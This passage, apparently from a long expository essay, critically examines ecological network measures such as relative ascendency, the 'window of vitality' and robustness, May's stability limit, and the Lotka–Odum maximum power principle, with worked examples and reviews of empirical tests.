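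The engineers' improvements usually raised both energetic efficiency and relative ascendency. However, adding a heat exchanger that returned waste heat to the basic gas turbine raised its energetic efficiency from 48% to 58%, while its relative ascendency fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56. The exchanger saved fuel and gave energy another route through the machine. Further additions to the gas turbine raised both measures, which were very closely correlated. In steam cycles with only feedwater heaters added, the correlation was weak.

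MacArthur's trade-off between efficiency and stability concerned animals that specialize to feed more effectively, which is closer to what engineers mean by efficiency. Ascendency and overhead add up to capacity, so when capacity is fixed, one can increase only if the other decreases. This does not mean that an ecosystem must waste energy to have alternative routes, although it may do so when those routes are less efficient, as in the Florida example.

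### A snapshot of flows

Relative ascendency describes how material moves during a chosen period. It does not show how the flows would change if something disturbed the system, and both engineering and ecological resilience depend on that response.

Lakes with identical flows can differ in resilience, as the phosphorus model from the previous section shows. With b = 0.6 and an inflow of 0.095, the clear lake loses about 0.17 units of phosphorus per unit of time and gains about 0.07 from its sediment. A second lake could have the same inflow and loss rule, but sediment that releases a constant 0.07 however much phosphorus is in the water. At equilibrium the two lakes have identical flows, and therefore identical capacity, ascendency and overhead. Yet the first lake returns from a small disturbance at a rate of 0.12, and the second at 0.6. A large enough pulse of phosphorus would also push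 the first lake into a turbid regime, which the second lake does not have.

Ulanowicz acknowledged part of this limit. He described the basic method as a single snapshot, noted that the indices leave out each species' biomass, and proposed extended versions that include biomass or a series of snapshots. These versions describe more of the system, but a series of snapshots still shows how a lake responds to a large disturbance only if one occurs during the measurements.

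Most snapshots are also partly guesswork, because ecologists can rarely measure every flow in a food web. They commonly measure how much of each organism is present and multiply it by a published metabolic rate. For example, if tiny animals contain 150 milligrams of carbon per square metre and eat 160% of their own mass each day, they consume 87,600 milligrams of carbon per square metre a year. Computer programs then adjust the estimates until what enters each group matches what leaves it. Two ecosystems may therefore have similar values of *a* partly because researchers filled the gaps in their data in similar ways.

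In 1980 Ulanowicz proposed that ecosystems develop so as to maximize ascendency, which he later softened to a tendency for it to increase. If so, ecologists should be able to observe ascendency rising and redundancy falling as an ecosystem matures. *Benchmarking Successional Progress in a Quantitative Food Web* reports that the only field study its authors knew of that had followed ascendency through the development of a single natural ecosystem did not find this trend. That result counts against the prediction, which was already decades old, but one ecosystem cannot refute a general tendency.

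Ulanowicz also reported that disturbed ecosystems often have a larger share of redundancy, and took this to mean that they become more resistant to further disturbance. The flows alone cannot support that conclusion. A disturbance might raise redundancy by removing a dominant species and leaving several minor ones with similar shares of the flow, and these survivors might be no better at withstanding the next disturbance. To test this, researchers would need to measure redundancy in many similar ecosystems, disturb them all equally, and record which recovered, how quickly, and which changed regime.

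Ulanowicz and colleagues instead looked at where real food webs lie between the extremes of almost no ascendency and almost no overhead. They assumed that any ecosystem at either extreme would soon have perished.

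## Do real ecosystems keep an intermediate balance?

Ulanowicz and his co-workers found that every food web in their collection fell within a limited range of network shapes, which they called the window of vitality, and concluded that lasting ecosystems balance order against flexibility. This conclusion depends on three claims: that real food webs cluster in one part of the possible range, that random networks would not cluster there too, and that ecosystems inside the cluster last longer than those outside it. The evidence for the first claim is fair, the second is doubtful, and no one has directly tested the third.

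### Links and roles

Zorach and Ulanowicz (2003), in *Quantifying the complexity of flow networks*, converted ascendency and overhead into two numbers that are easier to picture. If A is ascendency, Φ is overhead and T is total system throughput, then

n = 2^(A/T) and c = 2^(Φ/2T)

The number of roles, n, is roughly how many distinct jobs network members do. The link density, c, is the number of links per member, and the extra 2 in its exponent prevents each link from counting at both ends. Larger flows count more in both numbers, so a link that carries almost nothing barely adds to c.

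In simple networks, these formulas agree with common sense. If four members form a ring and each passes everything to the next, there are four roles and one link per member. If three members all feed each other equally, there are two links per member but only 1.5 roles, because the members do nearly the same job. Relative ascendency depends only on these two numbers:

a = ln n / (ln n + 2 ln c)

For example, *Circumscribed Complexity in Ecological Networks* (Ulanowicz, 2013) models a tidal marsh creek near Crystal River, Florida, as 17 compartments, each a species or a group treated as one. The creek has 2.40 roles and a link density of 1.93, so *a* is 0.40.

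### The four sides of the window

On a graph of link density (c) against the number of roles (n), the real food webs all lay within a rectangle, with c between 1 and about 3.01 and n between 2 and about 4.5. Ulanowicz and colleagues offered reasons for three of these four limits.

An ecosystem has at least two roles because it needs complementary processes, such as plants that build organic matter and other organisms that break it down.

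They explained the minimum link density of 1 by saying that a network below it would fall into separate pieces. But overhead is never negative, so link density c is at least 1 in every network, connected or not, and the window's lower limit excludes no networks. The earlier example with two sources and two sinks on separate routes is in two pieces, and its link density is exactly 1.

No theory predicts the maximum number of roles. Ecologists rarely find food chains with more than five steps, but attempts to explain this by the energy lost at each step had failed. None of the food webs had close to five roles, so Ulanowicz and colleagues set the limit at 4.5, which they described as "chosen arbitrarily". In 2013, Ulanowicz calculated a limit of about 4.4 by combining the maximum link density with the observation that a is usually near 0.40. This calculation assumes that a clusters near 0.40,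 so it cannot help explain why a does so.

### May's limit on complexity

The maximum link density comes from a result that Robert May published in 1972, the stability condition that Yang and colleagues compared with reactivity. In a random community where each species interacts with k others on average, the eigenvalues of the community matrix spread over a disc of radius σ√k, centred on −d. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths and d is how strongly each species limits itself. The community is stable if the whole disc lies to the left of zero, which requires

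σ√k < d

With σ = 0.25 and d = 1, a species can interact with up to 16 others. If the interactions are twice as strong, the limit falls to 4. A random community can therefore have many weak interactions or a few strong ones, but many strong interactions make it unstable.

Ulanowicz rewrote this condition in terms of flows. If c* is the link density a network would have if all its flows were equal, his limit is

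ln c ≤ 3 ln c* / (2√c*)

The right side reaches its maximum of 3/e (e is about 2.718) when ln c* = 2, or about 7.4 links per member. Link density therefore cannot exceed e^(3/e), or about 3.01. To support this limit, he cited a collection of food webs with about three links per species, and models of genetic networks that became unstable above about three.

A fixed limit of 3.01 could apply to every ecosystem only if self-limitation were about equally strong in all of them. May's condition depends on d, so species that limit themselves twice as strongly can have four times as many links. The food-web evidence also compares different quantities, because the count of three links per species ignores the size of the flows. *Robustness and Directed Structures in Ecological Flow Networks* (Haruna, 2013) lists ten of the larger webs from Ulanowicz's collection, and by a plain count they have between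 3.4 and 15.5 links per compartment.

One of the most detailed food webs, Florida Bay in the dry season, slightly exceeds the limit. It has 125 compartments, 2,135 flows and a link density of 3.10. Ulanowicz considered this acceptable because estimates of flows can be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the method used for many of them tends to make flows more equal, which raises c. This defence is reasonable, but with errors this large, only a food web far over the limit would be evidence against the limit.

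Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) tested May's result on 116 marine, freshwater and terrestrial food webs in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*. They calculated each web's community matrix and its dominant eigenvalue from models, widely used in fisheries management, that balance what each group eats against what it loses. They left out self-limitation so that only interactions between species affected the eigenvalue. Neither the number of species nor the proportion of possible links that existed was related to stability. May's combined measure, σ√k, explained only 4% of the variation in stability.

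The researchers then altered the matrices to find out why. Real food webs have many weak interactions and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced these interaction strengths with values drawn from a normal distribution, more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted, and complexity explained 64% of the variation in stability. May's mathematics is therefore correct for random communities, but real food webs differ from them in ways that largely cancel the effect.

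Ulanowicz's version partly allows for this, since weak links add little to c. Jacquet and colleagues also found that interactions tended to be weaker in webs with more species and links, which fits the trade-off between many weak links and a few strong ones. Still, their results give little reason to expect real ecosystems to become unstable at 3.01 in particular.

### A curve with its peak built in

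Ulanowicz and colleagues also wanted a score for how well a network balances ascendency and overhead. Thomas Wilhelm had suggested multiplying the two, which gives the highest score when they are equal, at a = 0.5. They preferred −a ln a, which has the same form as the entropy formula and peaks at 1/e, or about 0.37. But they saw no reason why nature should favour either value, so they added an adjustable exponent, β:

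F = −e · a^β · ln(a^β)

To find the peak, let x = a^β, so that F = −e · x ln x. This is zero when x = 1 and approaches zero as x approaches zero. Its slope is −e(ln x + 1), which is zero only at x = 1/e, where F = 1. F therefore peaks at a = e^(−1/β), which lies between 0 and 1 for every positive β. Changing β moves the peak, but no positive β makes the most ordered or the most flexible network score highest. Because the formula always gives the highest score to an intermediate balance, a high score cannot be evidence that such a balance is best.

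Ulanowicz and colleagues had hoped to determine β from data, but they did not have enough. They saw no clear pattern in where the food webs lay within the window, so they assumed that the safest place was the centre, farthest from all four sides. This gave a best value of 0.4596 for a and 1.288 for β.

Their article gives the centre as 3.25 roles and a link density (c) of 1.25, but these values do not produce that result. With c = 1.25, a = 1.179 / (1.179 + 0.446), or about 0.73. The midpoint between 1 and 3.01 is about 2, and c = 2 gives a = 1.179 / (1.179 + 1.386), or about 0.46. The 1.25 is almost certainly a misprint, and the rest of the calculation holds.

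A more serious difficulty is that the centre depends on which quantities the axes show. If they showed ascendency and overhead instead of n and c, the centre of the same window would be at three roles and a link density of about 1.74, where a is 0.50. The best a also depends on the arbitrary limit on roles. It would be 0.44 if the limit were 4 instead of 4.5, and 0.47 if the limit were 5.

The rectangle also allows a far wider range of balances than its name suggests, from a = 0.24 at two roles and a link density of 3.01 to a = 1 along the entire side where c = 1. A ring with no overhead can therefore lie on the edge of the window. In *Information Across the Ecological Hierarchy*, Ulanowicz used "window of vitality" for a much narrower interval, from 0.35 to 0.45, in which a tends to fall, so a network can be inside one window and outside the other.

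### High scores for almost everyone

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so very different networks get similar scores. The table compares the simplest version, with β = 1, with the version based on the window's centre.

| Relative ascendency, a | F with β = 1 | F with β = 1.288 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
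| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

With β = 1, a network that is a quarter order and three-quarters flexibility (a = 0.25) scores exactly the same as one that is half of each (a = 0.5), because 0.25 × ln 4 equals 0.5 × ln 2. Every network between them scores at least 0.94, so scores differ little across this range.

De Jonge, Schückel and Baird (2019), in *Subsets of food webs cannot be used as a substitute*, encountered this problem in the Ems estuary. They built 30 carbon-flow models of three parts of the estuary, with 11 to 57 compartments each. Some covered the full food web, and others only part of it, such as the fish or the birds. Relative ascendency (*a*) varied by 0.15, mostly depending on which part of the web a model covered. If *a* rises from 0.35 to 0.50 with β = 1, F changes by only 0.06. The researchers could not recommend F, which ecologists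 usually call robustness, as a practical measure because its range was too limited.

The position of the peak can reverse the advice, even though the score may hardly change. Ulanowicz and colleagues calculated how an extra unit of each flow would affect robustness in Cone Spring, a small, well-studied ecosystem with an a of 0.418. Because this is below the peak at 0.46, they concluded that the spring could safely become more ordered, and they favoured larger flows along its main route, from plants to dead matter to bacteria. They then added 8,000 kilocalories per square metre per year along this route to imitate nutrient pollution. This raised a to 0.529, and their method now favoured small side routes instead.

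With β = 1, however, the best a is 0.37, and Cone Spring would already be too ordered before any pollution. Ulanowicz and colleagues cautioned that if their optimum was too high, the warning would come too late.

### Fewer compartments, more order

There is reasonable evidence that food webs cluster around a central value. Ulanowicz reported in 2013 that webs with more than 13 compartments, from a wide range of habitats, lay close to a = 0.40. In *Relative ascendency predicts food web robustness*, Canning and Death (2018) also found that most of their 120 food webs lay around a central value. Their webs were qualitative, meaning they recorded who eats whom but not how much.

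But the value of a depends partly on how finely ecologists divide an ecosystem. In the invented food chain from the previous section, a was 0.47 with two grazer species listed separately and 0.54 with only one. An ecologist who put both species in a single compartment would also get 0.54, even though the ecosystem hadn't changed. By the 2009 standard, the food chain is almost perfectly balanced at 0.47 and too rigid at 0.54.

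Real food webs show the same effect. Ulanowicz and colleagues noted that almost all the webs above their optimum were early descriptions with only a few compartments, and that more detailed webs tended to have lower values. De Jonge and colleagues found that incomplete webs significantly changed the size of the window. Leaving out the small webs makes the cluster tighter. But they are left out because they are poor descriptions, so their high values don't show that real ecosystems can be that ordered.

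### Would random networks do the same?

A cluster is evidence of a special balance only if networks without that balance would usually lie elsewhere. Zorach and Ulanowicz's random networks did spread outside the window, but the result depends on how the random networks are made, and other comparisons found less difference. Ulanowicz and Wolff (1991), in *Ecosystem flow networks*, found it hard to tell the patterns of links in real ecosystems from those in random networks, although the sizes of the flows were distributed very differently from ordinary random numbers.

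A simple calculation shows how far the number of compartments and links can account for the cluster. Suppose a network has N members and L equal flows, and every member has the same number of links in and out. Each flow is 1/L of the total, and each member sends and receives 1/N of it. Ascendency per unit of flow is then ln(N²/L), and capacity is ln L, so

a = 2 ln N / ln L − 1

This formula contains nothing about biology or survival. For a model of Narragansett Bay in Haruna's list, with 32 compartments and 158 links, the formula gives 0.37. Haruna's figures for one of the ten webs are inconsistent, but for six of the other nine the formula gives values between 0.37 and 0.42, all within the range that Ulanowicz considered typical of real ecosystems. The comparison is rough because it ignores imports, exports and respiration, but we should expect a value near 0.4 from many networks of about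 this size.

The formula works less well for webs with many links. For the remaining three webs, which have 8 or more links per compartment, it gives values of *a* between 0.25 and 0.29. For Florida Bay in the dry season, it gives 0.26, while the value calculated from the estimated flows is 0.38. The values differ because the flows are unequal, which fits Ulanowicz and Wolff's finding that the sizes of flows distinguish real ecosystems. If many detailed food webs have flows unequal enough to bring *a* back to about 0.4, that would need an explanation much more than the cluster around 0.4 does by itself.

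Stable random networks may also settle near the same value. Robert Christian told Ulanowicz and colleagues that the stable networks in a large collection of weighted random networks approached an a very close to 1/e. This would suggest that stability favours an intermediate balance if the unstable networks had different values, but if they also approached 1/e, the value would follow from how the networks were made. Ulanowicz and colleagues concluded only that β might be close to 1 and their optimum too high.

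In January 2026, Wei and Zhou asked whether a network can reach a = 1/e at all. A network of two members can't, because each can send material only to the other, so a is always 1. They proved that for any network of three or more members, some arrangement of flows reaches 1/e exactly. They started with a network in which every member feeds all the others equally, where a is below 1/e, and gradually shifted the flow towards a single ring, where a is 1. Since a changes smoothly, it must pass through 1/e. With seven members, this happens when each sends about 77% of its output to the next member in the ring and divides the rest equally among the other five.

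The proof applies equally to networks of trade, traffic or food. Wei and Zhou took the idea that ecosystems tend towards 1/e from earlier work and did not test it. Their result answers the possible objection that the optimum might be unreachable, but because any network of three or more members can reach it, an ecosystem that does so is not very remarkable.

### Do balanced food webs last longer?

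Canning and Death came closest to testing whether relative ascendency is related to survival. They measured how fragile each of their 120 food webs was when species went extinct at random, and compared this with several measures of the web's structure. Relative ascendency predicted fragility best, and did much better than MacArthur's index or connectance (the proportion of possible links that exist). They attributed this to relative ascendency accounting for both the number of links and how they are distributed among species.

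The strong relationship with fragility supports relative ascendency as a measure of structure, but it doesn't show that an intermediate value is best. If fragility simply increases with a, the least ordered food web is the safest, and the window's limit on flexibility has no support. To find a balance, researchers would have to show that webs become more fragile on both sides of it. Extinctions in a diagram also leave out much of what happens in nature. A predator with five kinds of prey in the diagram may still starve after losing one, if the other four are rare or hard to catch.

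Haruna's results suggest that the answer also depends on what the network has to keep doing. He removed links at random from the ten real food webs, 1,000 times each, and measured how much of each network stayed connected. He compared the food webs with random networks that had the same average number of links, and with others that also matched how unevenly the links were shared among members.

Haruna measured how well food webs keep two kinds of connection, coherence and circulation, when damaged. For coherence, flows count as connected if they share a source or a destination, directly or through a series of other flows. For circulation, material must be able to pass from one flow to another and back. The real webs usually kept coherence slightly better than random networks, which were already close to the maximum, but usually kept circulation worse. A food web can therefore be robust in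 coherence and fragile in circulation under the same damage. Haruna did not measure a, so his results neither support nor contradict the window, but they make it less likely that one number could rank ecosystems by robustness.

A direct test would compare how long ecosystems last inside and outside the window. The existing collections don't allow this comparison because they describe ecosystems that still existed when they were studied, usually over a single year or season. Ecologists have no matching set of food webs from ecosystems that later collapsed. If every known web lies inside the window, there are also none outside it to compare. Webs outside the window may have perished or never formed, or the methods ecologists use to fill gaps in their data may make them hard to find.

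Engineers have used the window as a design target for power grids and water networks, according to *Information Across the Ecological Hierarchy*. They can test whether it works more easily than ecologists can, because they can simulate grids with a values of 0.4 and 0.6, cut the same number of lines in each, and count how many customers lose power. A good result would justify using the target for grids, regardless of why food webs have similar values.

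## Does natural selection favour systems that maximize power?

Spare pathways can reduce an ecosystem's output, as in the Florida wetland example. According to an older theory, the maximum power principle, natural selection pushes living systems towards higher output by favouring those that capture and use energy at the greatest useful rate. Power means energy per unit of time. Ulanowicz's ascendency refines the idea by including how the flows are channelled as well as their total.

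### Lotka's argument

The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka published the argument in two short papers in 1922. He started from Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete for available energy, or energy that can do work. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, he reasoned that the organisms best at capturing this energy and using it to preserve their species must have the advantage.

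If two plants compete for the same light, the better one spreads and the other declines. This changes which plant uses the energy, but not necessarily how much energy living things use in total. If a plant appears that can grow on bare ground, where the light was unused, selection preserves it and total energy use rises. The total mass of living things also rises if there is unused matter to build it from.

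Even when matter is limited, organisms can use more energy by passing the same matter through the life cycle faster. Lotka calculated that the yearly food production of the United States, about 137 trillion kilocalories, could support 105 million people. If farmers doubled the growth rate of their crops and harvested twice a year, the land could feed twice as many people with the same average amount of crop standing in the fields.

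Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to make the total energy flow as large as the constraints on the system allow. He was less certain that evolution does the same, since selection can only act on the types of organism that arise. But he thought there were so many possible types that some able to increase the flow would probably appear eventually. His second paper, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, proposed that selection works alongside the laws of thermodynamics. Those laws rule out certain events but do not determine which of the others happen, and Lotka thought selection could help determine that.

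The argument applies only while some available energy remains unused. Lotka wrote that when the supply is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that uses its energy most efficiently. Efficiency still helps when the supply can expand, but if two species are equally efficient, the one better at tapping new sources has the advantage. He acknowledged that he had not worked out what "compatible with the constraints" meant, and much of the later dispute is about that phrase.

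### Why power peaks at intermediate efficiency

The ecologist Howard T. Odum had wondered why photosynthesis was so inefficient. In 1955, he and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued that a process delivers the most useful power when its efficiency, the share of the energy used that ends up as useful work, is about half of the ideal maximum. They also argued that selection favours systems working at this point.

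The trade-off exists because speed causes losses. Physics Today (1984) illustrates this with falling water that turns a paddle wheel to lift a weight. With unlimited time, the machine could turn all the available energy into work, but in a finite time it must lose some.

A battery makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose a battery with voltage V and internal resistance r drives a motor or other load with resistance R. The current is V/(R + r), so the power reaching the load is

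P = V²R/(R + r)²

The rest of the energy heats the battery. The same current passes through both resistances, so the efficiency is η = R/(R + r). Substituting this into the first equation gives

P = (V²/r) × η(1 − η)

The product η(1 − η) is largest when η = 0.5, where R = r. The maximum power is V²/(4r), and at any other efficiency the load receives a fraction 4η(1 − η) of this maximum. At 90% efficiency, the fraction is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 36%.

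The table also shows what happens if the battery holds only 100 units of energy. It gives running time relative to the battery's running time at peak power.

| Load resistance | Efficiency | Power, as share of peak | Running time | Total useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/9 | 10% | 36% | 0.56 | 10 |
| r | 50% | 100% | 1 | 50 |
| 3r | 75% | 75% | 2 | 75 |
| 9r | 90% | 36% | 5 | 90 |

The load that draws power fastest gets less work out of the battery than either of the two more efficient loads. This matches Lotka's exception for limited supplies. Hall and McWhirter, who develop Odum's approach, write in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (2023) that Odum and Pinkerton made a similar exception in their 1955 article, accepting that higher efficiency is best where raw materials are scarce. In *Application of Finite-Time and Control Thermodynamics to Biological Processes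 at Multiple Scales* (2018), Roach, Salamon and colleagues likewise argue from thermodynamic theory that living systems generally maximize power early in their development and efficiency over longer periods.

### What the 50% figure assumes

The battery calculation assumes that voltage is constant, current is proportional to voltage, and only the two resistances use energy. It also assumes that only the load can change. If evolution could instead halve the internal resistance while the load stayed at the old value of r, power would rise by 78% and efficiency from 50% to 67%. A better-built organism can therefore gain both speed and efficiency.

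The efficiency at which a machine delivers the most power varies between machines. Odum and Pinkerton used Atwood's machine, in which a heavy weight falls and pulls up a lighter one over a pulley. With a small load, the machine moves fast but does little work, and most of the energy turns into heat when the heavy weight hits the ground. With a load almost as heavy as the falling weight, it wastes little energy but barely moves. *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems*, a review by Glazier (2024), cites a calculation that puts maximum power at 61.8% efficiency instead of 50%.

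The higher figure follows from the equations of motion. Let the efficiency e be the lighter weight divided by the heavier one. Starting from rest without friction, the weights accelerate at a rate proportional to (1 − e)/(1 + e), and the time to travel a given distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the acceleration. Power is therefore proportional to

e√((1 − e)/(1 + e))

Atwood's machine delivers the most power when its efficiency e satisfies e² + e = 1, which gives e = 0.618. The difference from 50% hardly matters in practice, since power at 50% efficiency is still 96% of the peak. At 90% efficiency, however, the machine delivers 69% of its greatest power, compared with 36% for the battery. *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production* therefore treats the best load as something researchers must measure for each system.

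Animals also need energy just to stay alive, unlike these machines. Suppose an animal needs 8 units of food energy a day to survive and can turn anything beyond that into growth. If it absorbs 10 units, it grows by 2 and has an efficiency of 20%. If it absorbs 20, it grows by 12 and has an efficiency of 60%. The animal therefore grows more efficiently when it grows faster, at least until it needs more energy for something else.

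### Do living things show the trade-off?

Glazier found only a few clear cases in which greater power went with lower efficiency. One is the water flea *Daphnia*, which absorbs a smaller share of its food when it eats faster. Positive relationships were common. Microbes that grow faster often grow more efficiently, and so do many animals, from snails and insects to fish and mice. Glazier also found that faster production tended to be more efficient across 20 animal populations. He suggests that trade-offs occur mainly when organisms obtain resources, and that speed and efficiency tend to rise together when organisms use them.

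These findings count against a universal trade-off between power and efficiency, but neither they nor evidence for the trade-off shows whether selection favours power. UT Austin's *Physicists Reveal Muscles’ Molecular Secret to Balancing Strength and Stamina* describes a robot that imitates muscle contraction and becomes more efficient but less powerful as researchers adjust one setting. The robot supports the physics behind Odum and Pinkerton's claim, but it did not evolve, so it is not evidence that selection favours power.

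Hall, Nancy Harris and Ariel Lugo looked for maximum power in the Luquillo forest of Puerto Rico. They expected net photosynthesis, the energy plants capture minus what they respire, to be greatest partway up the mountain. Photosynthesis is highest near sea level, but heat also makes respiration high there. Near the top, clouds reduce photosynthesis and cooler air reduces respiration. They measured both in columns of forest at different elevations. Net photosynthesis peaked at an intermediate elevation, as they predicted, and efficiency there was also intermediate.

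Hall and McWhirter count this as evidence that the principle guides the evolution of forests. But cloud and temperature could produce the same peak without selection for power. The survey compared forests in different climates, while the principle concerns competitors in the same place. A more direct test would measure whether the trees that take over at a given elevation capture more useful energy than the trees they replace.

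Odum reported a similar hump in experimental communities of phytoplankton under different light intensities. This result has the same limitation, because it shows how production responds to light, not which community would outcompete the others.

### Tests in competition

John DeLong reported in 2008 that the maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments. These experiments test the principle more directly than a survey does, but a rival rule, the R* rule, can make the same prediction. R* is the lowest level of the limiting resource at which a species can maintain its population, and the rule predicts that the species with the lowest R* will win.

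Suppose fresh medium with 10 units of sugar per litre replaces a tenth of a culture every hour. Species A can maintain itself when the sugar falls to 1 unit per litre, but species B needs 2. Species A will lower the sugar to 1 and drive B out. A then consumes 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 units per litre per hour, whereas B on its own would have consumed 0.8. A has both the lower R* and the greater energy intake, so the outcome cannot show which of the two selection favours.

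The rules can give different predictions when the limiting resource is not the source of energy. Trees, for example, get energy from light but may run short of nutrients. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, modelled trees that compete for both and divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood. The strategy with the greatest energy intake was different from the one with the lowest R*, which put the most energy into roots. The winning trees followed neither strategy. This result comes from a model, but it shows that even simple competition between plants need not favour the greatest power.

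Tests on whole ecosystems are rarer. In *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016) found 520 papers that cited Lotka's first paper or Odum and Pinkerton's article, but surprisingly few ecosystem ecologists using the principle. They mention DeLong's study and a 2006 study by Cai and colleagues as signs of continuing interest. They also found no widely accepted theoretical derivation of the principle.

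### Fast cells and thrifty cells

Lotka wrote mainly about competing organisms, while Odum applied the principle to whole ecosystems. This extension is unreliable because an organism can gain an advantage by wasting a resource it shares with others.

Cells that live on sugar, for example, can ferment it, which releases energy quickly but leaves much of the energy in waste products such as alcohol, or respire it, which can be slower but extracts far more energy from each molecule. Suppose a fast cell uses 6 units of sugar an hour and gets 2 units of energy from each, while an efficient cell uses 1 unit and gets 8. The fast cell gets 12 units of energy an hour and the efficient one gets 8, so the fast cell multiplies sooner. But a population of fast cells would get only 1,200 units of energy from 600 units of sugar, while a population of efficient cells would get 4,800.

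In 2001, Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer modelled the evolutionary conflict between using sugar quickly and using it efficiently. When all the cells shared one supply, the fast, wasteful cells outcompeted the efficient ones, even though this left the population worse off. Efficient cells could succeed when cells and sugar moved around little, because the sugar a cell left unused then went mostly to its relatives.

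This complicates Lotka's view that selection favours thrifty organisms when resources are scarce. Thrift benefits an organism only if it or its relatives can keep what it saves. Selection for power in individuals can also reduce the useful power of a population. If sugar arrives at a steady rate and the cells use all of it, replacing thrifty cells with fast ones cuts the population's useful power by three-quarters. Other microbes may recover some of the loss by feeding on the alcohol, so the effect on the whole ecosystem depends on which species are present.

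Hall and McWhirter acknowledge that Lotka and Odum were ambiguous about the level at which selection works. They say modern science usually explains effects on whole systems as the combined result of selection on individuals, and consider the issue unimportant for their discussion. Selection on individuals can produce ecosystem-wide patterns, but when it favours fast cells, the combined result may be to reduce useful power.

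### Could evidence refute the principle?

Supporters have used "power" for several quantities. Lotka meant all the available energy that living things absorb and dissipate. Odum and Pinkerton meant useful power, which excludes waste heat. Odum later switched to emergy, the total energy of one kind, such as sunlight, that goes directly or indirectly into making something. This let him compare energy in different forms, but Hall and McWhirter concede that nobody has a clear rule for how far back to count the energy inputs. A system could increase one of these quantities while another fell, as the sugar-eating cells show.

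Hall and McWhirter prefer to count only energy that an organism uses for survival and reproduction. This avoids treating any fire or waste of heat as an evolutionary success. But it makes the principle nearly true by definition, since selection favours whatever improves survival and reproduction. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that Lotka's idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Physics does require organisms to have energy, but it doesn't imply that the organism with the most energy leaves the most offspring. For example, an animal that takes more risks to gather more food may be eaten before it can reproduce.

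The qualification about constraints makes the principle even harder to test. Odum accepted that parts of a system could work at more than 50% efficiency if they specialized in storage and so increased the power of the whole. Efficiencies below 50% are also easy to explain, because the efficiencies of successive steps multiply, so seven steps at 50% each have a combined efficiency of less than 1%. Unless researchers specify the steps and constraints in advance, almost any efficiency could fit the principle.

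Winding rivers can also be read as evidence for or against the principle. A river would release the energy of its water faster if it ran straight downhill, which seems to count against the principle. Hall and McWhirter argue that winding streams collect and dissipate more energy along the way, and so count river networks in its favour. Rivers do not reproduce, so natural selection in Lotka's sense cannot explain their shape.

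Odum thought that the maximum power principle, like natural selection, was extremely difficult or even impossible to test directly. But biologists do test specific predictions about natural selection, and they could test the principle in the same way. They could measure how speed and efficiency trade off in a microbe, predict which combination gives the most useful power, and then let many separate populations evolve under a steady food supply. If most of the populations evolved a different combination, the principle would have failed for that microbe under those conditions.

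Supporters also point to the long history of life. Hall and McWhirter cite research on six energy revolutions, each of which increased the energy available to the biosphere or to human societies. Three occurred in Earth's history, including the origin of photosynthesis, and three in human history, including farming and industry. Geerat Vermeij and colleagues argued in a 2025 article that theories based on a steady state cannot explain the long-term rise in power and in the number of species. *Energetics and evolutionary fitness* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening of that article.

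This history fits Lotka's prediction that organisms will tap unused energy when they can. It is weaker evidence that selection generally favours high power. Early life used little energy, so as organisms diversified, the highest power among them was likely to rise even if most lineages had no tendency to gain power. Low-powered organisms, including lizards and other cold-blooded animals, have also persisted.

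### Power at the edge of stability

A system that reaches maximum power may recover poorly from disturbance. *Linking power, efficiency, and bifurcations in consumer–resource systems*, a 2025 preprint, proves this for a standard model of a consumer and its prey in which each consumer's feeding rate has an upper limit. The consumer's output is greatest exactly at the boundary between steady populations and repeating population cycles. At that boundary the return rate is zero, so the system has no engineering resilience.

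A numerical example shows how quickly recovery weakens. Suppose prey at density n grow at the rate n(1 − n), each consumer eats at the rate n/(0.2 + n), and consumers die at a rate of 0.2. The table shows the equilibrium as consumers get better at turning prey into new consumers. Output is the rate at which they produce new consumers.

| Conversion efficiency | Prey density | Output | Return rate |
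|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 0.60 | 0.0640 | 0.100 |
| 28.0% | 0.50 | 0.0700 | 0.071 |
| 28.9% | 0.45 | 0.0715 | 0.035 |
| 30.0% | 0.40 | 0.0720 | 0 |

Raising the efficiency from 28% to 30% adds less than 3% to output but removes the system's ability to settle back to equilibrium. Above 30%, the two populations begin to cycle. The cycles are small at first, so the populations can persist while fluctuating. According to the preprint, evolution reaches maximum power only if the trade-offs involved in improving the consumer's traits meet specific conditions, so selection could stop short of 30% or go past it.

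Lotka's argument has even less bearing on rare shocks, because it is about how fast organisms gain and use energy, relative to one another, under their current conditions. In Holling's savanna, the productive grasses took over under steady grazing, much as Lotka would have expected, but the pasture then failed in a drought. The principle gives some reason to expect maximizers to spread where energy is plentiful and conditions stay steady, but not to expect them to survive the next severe drought.

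A defender of the maximum power principle could count drought among the constraints, and Lotka's wording could be read to allow this. He wrote of energy going into "channels favorable to the preservation of the species", which could include the deep roots of a drought-resistant grass. But those roots bring little advantage in a wet decade, so whether selection maintains them depends partly on how often droughts occur.

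## Is the redundancy of ecosystems a product of selection?

Selection under frequent drought may explain why a savanna grass keeps its deep roots. It is less clear whether selection can explain why a savanna has several kinds of grass, which leaves grazers with food when one kind fails. Ecologists use the term functional redundancy when several species perform the same function and one can replace another. Functional redundancy usually also gives energy and matter parallel routes through the ecosystem, which Ulanowicz's measure of redundancy is meant to quantify.

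Redundancy may stabilize an ecosystem without existing for that reason. Trees that shade a stream keep it cool enough for trout, but they did not evolve leaves for that purpose. Ecologists would have to show that redundancy is common because systems with more of it lasted longer or left more successors than systems with less before they could call it a product of selection for stability.

### What selection requires

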